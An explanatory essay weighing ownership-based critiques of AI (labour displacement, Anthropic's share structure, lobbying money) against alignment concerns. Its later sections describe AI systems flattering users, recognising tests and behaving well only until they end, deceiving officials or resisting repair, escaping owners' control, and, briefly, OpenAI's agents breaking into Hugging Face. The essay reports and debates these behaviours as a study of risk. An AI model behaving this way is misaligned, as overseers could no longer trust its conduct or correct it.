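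The other network, Public First, does warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and it wants binding rules for the laboratories. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's associated non-profit, according to Gage, though Sledge reports that the company barred spending its money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million himself. The two networks spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one New York candidate, Alex Bores.

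Super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million on the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety groups and from populists who object to who controls AI. Leading the Future did badly in close contests. Gage counts three competitive general-election races, all lost, while Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one, also lost. These losses don't prove that voters were punishing the industry, because Democrats won by a landslide and Hashim doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests.

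The spending rules out the idea that the AI industry as a whole promotes extinction warnings to escape regulation. Suspicion of Anthropic is more reasonable, because it markets itself as the careful lab and gains when voters fear that other labs are careless. It may also be able to afford strict rules more easily than smaller competitors. But that benefit would come from more regulation of frontier AI, and states could still sue over the harms chatbots cause now.

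## Who controls AI, and whether AI can be controlled

Sampath wants citizens to take political control of data because he fears what a few companies will do with it. His fear rests on a broader claim that the danger of AI depends mainly on who owns and directs it. Many alignment researchers start from a different worry, that no one, whether a billionaire or an elected committee, yet knows how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend.

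### How ownership could make AI harmful

According to the ownership claim, owners decide what to build, and they build what is profitable. A firm that uses a machine more gently than its rivals do is at a competitive disadvantage. The gains go to shareholders and the losses to wage earners.

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, illustrates this with a medical practice. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give the doctor five times as many patients and dismiss four colleagues. The software is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which happens.

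Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, made a political version of the claim in a 2023 New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted. He wrote that the real risks of artificial general intelligence "are political and won't be fixed by taming rebellious robots". He expected its makers to follow Uber in selling cheap services to users and public agencies, then raising prices once these customers depended on them. O’Sullivan objects that making alignment the central problem assumes the challenge is technical rather than political.

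Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, takes the claim furthest in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour, and that a country's production and military power have depended on its population. If AI and robots could replace those people, elites would have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income, and might see no reason for the masses to exist. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but it would be an existential catastrophe that could happen without any machine disobeying its owner.

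Carvalho also expects a few firms to control much of the world's cognitive labour. That outcome depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, and Chinese developers already give away smaller and cheaper models, as Schneier on Security points out, so this part of the forecast is doubtful. The argument about people losing their usefulness does not depend on a monopoly.

### When fifty workers can do the work of a hundred

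The Marxist case about jobs is clearest in Macroscan's *AI and Employment*, first published in June 2024 in People's Democracy, the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist). In its example, 100 workers make 100 units of output, and AI halves the labour each unit needs. Macroscan argues that under capitalism the owner dismisses 50 workers, but that in a socialist society all 100 could work half the hours for the same pay, or work their old hours, make 200 units and earn twice as much.

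Some invented wages show where the gain goes. If each worker originally earns 0.6 units of output, the possibilities are:

| | Jobs | Hours per worker | Output | Total wages | Left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | Full | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Dismissal | 50 | Full | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Shared hours | 100 | Half | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Doubled output | 100 | Full | 200 | 120 | 80 |

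Dismissing the 50 workers adds 30 units to profit, exactly what they used to earn. It also cuts the wage cost per unit from 0.6 to 0.3, so a firm that dismisses workers can undercut one that shares out the hours. Macroscan adds that the newly unemployed compete for the remaining jobs, which weakens everyone's bargaining position and may push wages down.

A worker-owned firm would face the same rival, and could lose its customers if its members voted for shorter hours. Macroscan avoids this difficulty by comparing whole societies instead of firms, but a government could also change the result without abolishing private ownership. It could shorten the working week for every firm at once, or tax the extra profit and spend it on people who lost their jobs.

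The traditional reply comes from David Ricardo, the nineteenth-century British economist. He argued that higher profits give owners more to invest, and that this investment eventually creates more jobs than there would have been without the machines. Macroscan answers that new machines keep arriving, so the recovery in jobs may never come. It also argues that owners invest when they expect to sell more, but dismissed workers buy less.

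Macroscan argues that Europe avoided ever-rising unemployment from machinery because 50 million Europeans emigrated and European goods destroyed craft jobs in colonies such as India. Europe in effect exported its unemployment, which India cannot do today. But Western Europe had very low unemployment in the 1960s, when it was losing its last colonies. State spending could help to explain that, though Macroscan argues that such spending no longer works under today's form of capitalism.

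Evidence from India's software industry is thin. Subhamoy Maitra, a computer scientist at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, argued in a May Day article for The Wire that AI is not eliminating programmers' jobs. In his view, employers use the threat of AI to push down pay, as happened to data entry operators two decades ago. Maitra gives no figures for pay or hiring. A fall in programmers' pay without a fall in their numbers would support him, but if both fell, replacement by AI would be a simpler explanation.

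Maitra also says that AI tools produce basic code but struggle with real software systems, so he considers programmers indispensable. That looks out of date, because Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, a figure that appears among the safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Votes and money at Anthropic

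Anthropic is a useful test of the ownership claim because it has separated ownership from control. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one special share, which the seven co-founders hold through a joint company, carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Ordinary shareholders divide the other 49.9%. Anthropic warned them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

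The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2% before the sale, according to a report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and can do so without losing a say over the controlling share.

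So it is wrong to say that whoever owns most of Anthropic runs it, but the broader complaint, that a handful of people make decisions for everybody else, fits the company well. Seven founders and the trust's four current members hold most of the formal power, and the public elected none of them. A paralegal whose job Claude replaces has no vote, and would gain only a negligible one by buying shares.

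The founders also face market pressure, despite their formal control. Zinner puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September. Even a founder with no interest in personal wealth has to find that money. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

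Calvin also complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. More generally, he argues for a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises standards for the whole industry, and he thinks this works far better when that company is at the front. He can point to costly decisions, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. But a company that must stay at the front to do good cannot easily slow down when its rivals don't.

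Financial power outweighed the board's formal control at OpenAI. O'Sullivan recounts how the board tried to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main funder but had no formal power over the board, offered to hire them. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

AI companies can still choose to slow down. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. But it announced this after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

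### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line. Several different goals can produce the same score. A chatbot trained on people's ratings might learn to help them or merely to please them, and the difference shows only when the truth is unwelcome. Schneier on Security notes that the major models still flatter people more than humans do. A more capable system might recognise a test, behave well until it ended, and then pursue a different goal.

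A laboratory owned by its workers or by the Indian government would have as much trouble as a private company telling whether a model has learned a good goal or only behaves as if it had. Public control can answer complaints about copyright and energy. Public institutions trained Switzerland's Apertus, which Schneier on Security recommends as an alternative to commercial AI, on properly licensed data, using public computers and hydropower. But training a model this way does not reveal what goals it has learned.

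Alignment researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, published in November 2026, Rohan Subramani (RohanS, 2026) was about 90% confident that today's systems reasonably balance what developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases, but he believed that misbehaviour in the remaining few could by itself make an existential catastrophe more than 10% likely. If he is right, years of good behaviour in ordinary use would be weak evidence that AI is safe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals.

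Companies try to detect such faults before they cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke hidden bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that each method has shortcomings.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across their behaviour without anyone noticing. It also expects its safeguards to limit the damage from lesser faults. But the company admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

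METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of the report.

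This reassurance depends on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, so it will not last if they keep improving. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk of catastrophe low, this time from AI that automates research. But METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by mid-July.

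Ownership can also affect what the public learns about AI. Anthropic, the company under examination, had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, so it could have kept the results from the public. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. A law could take away the company's power to withhold such results.

### Four cases

An AI may or may not do what its controllers intend, and those controllers may or may not answer to the public. That gives four cases, although few writers hold either view in so pure a form:

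| Case | Ownership critics | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI, concentrated control | Dangerous: it serves its owners at other people's expense | The technical problem is solved, but some fear rule by a few |
| Aligned AI, democratic control | The aim: people can share the gains | The aim, if people also prevent misuse |
| Misaligned AI, concentrated control | Dangerous: owners put profit before safety | Dangerous: the AI may escape its owners' control |
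| Misaligned AI, democratic control | Less dangerous: the public can demand repairs | Dangerous: a capable AI may resist or hide from repair |

Critics who focus on who owns AI want to redistribute power. O'Sullivan suggests public or cooperative ownership of key computing resources, a say for workers in how algorithms manage them, and citizens' assemblies with authority over contentious uses of AI. Alignment researchers want better training and testing, or more time. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated how to divide money and effort between the two.

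Critics who focus on who owns AI and alignment researchers disagree most sharply about misaligned AI under democratic control. The critics may be thinking of an AI welfare system that wrongly cuts off poor families, which officials could correct once voters complained, while the researchers are thinking of a system that can deceive those officials. Which of these is the right model depends on how capable AI becomes, so anyone who wants to rely on voters and officials to correct AI needs a view on superintelligence.

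### Aligned to whom?

Software that identifies union organisers so an employer can fire them is aligned in the engineers' usual sense, because it does what its user intends. Critics concerned with who owns AI can therefore ask "aligned to whom?", and better training methods don't resolve that question.

According to Legal Theory Blog's *Resnik & Hosseini on Debatable Alignment* (2026), David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini define the problem by human values instead, and add a category of "debatable alignment". But people disagree about values, so someone still has to choose among them. Some writers on alignment take this seriously. Before their debate on slowing AI down, Herd and cousin_it debated how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few.

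Alignment researchers can reply that if a model has learned the wrong goal, changing the company's owner, for example by transferring its shares to a public trust, does not correct that goal. Asking whom an AI should obey also assumes that someone can make it obey.

New owners could, however, decide not to build the next model. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* asked whether a democratic majority for creating "god-like" AI exists anywhere. A public with real authority could refuse to build it, which is hard for a company with rivals to do. But democratic control would not guarantee caution, because voters may support a race if they fear another country more than they fear the machine. O'Sullivan's other proposals include proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research, both of which someone who feared only misalignment could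 support.

### Writers who join the two accounts

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He also warns that AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years, with drives that differ from those of any human overseer. In his account, the market makes a technical failure more likely, so a critic of capitalism and an alignment researcher could worry about the same event.

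Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* opens with Larry Page, the billionaire co-founder of Google, who considers superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". An owner who would accept humanity's replacement has less reason to pay for control, so the choice of owner is part of the alignment problem. Critics of AI's ownership usually assume instead that owners want obedient machines.

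Schneier on Security accepts that capitalism and technology influence each other but argues for treating their problems separately. It leaves factual errors by AI to engineers and proposes taxes, antitrust law and wider duties for companies to address job losses. The essay's own example of AI flattery shows how hard the problems are to separate, because developers choose to train models that please their users. It also opposes slowing AI down, arguing that China's success with open models makes pledges to do so futile.

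These remedies can conflict. Carvalho, like Schneier on Security, relies on competition policy to keep AI from concentrating wealth and power. But if Benton is right about how competition affects safety, breaking one laboratory into three could spread power more widely while adding two competitors to the race. Merging all the laboratories into a single public project might slow the race, but it would put the most powerful AI under one organization's control.
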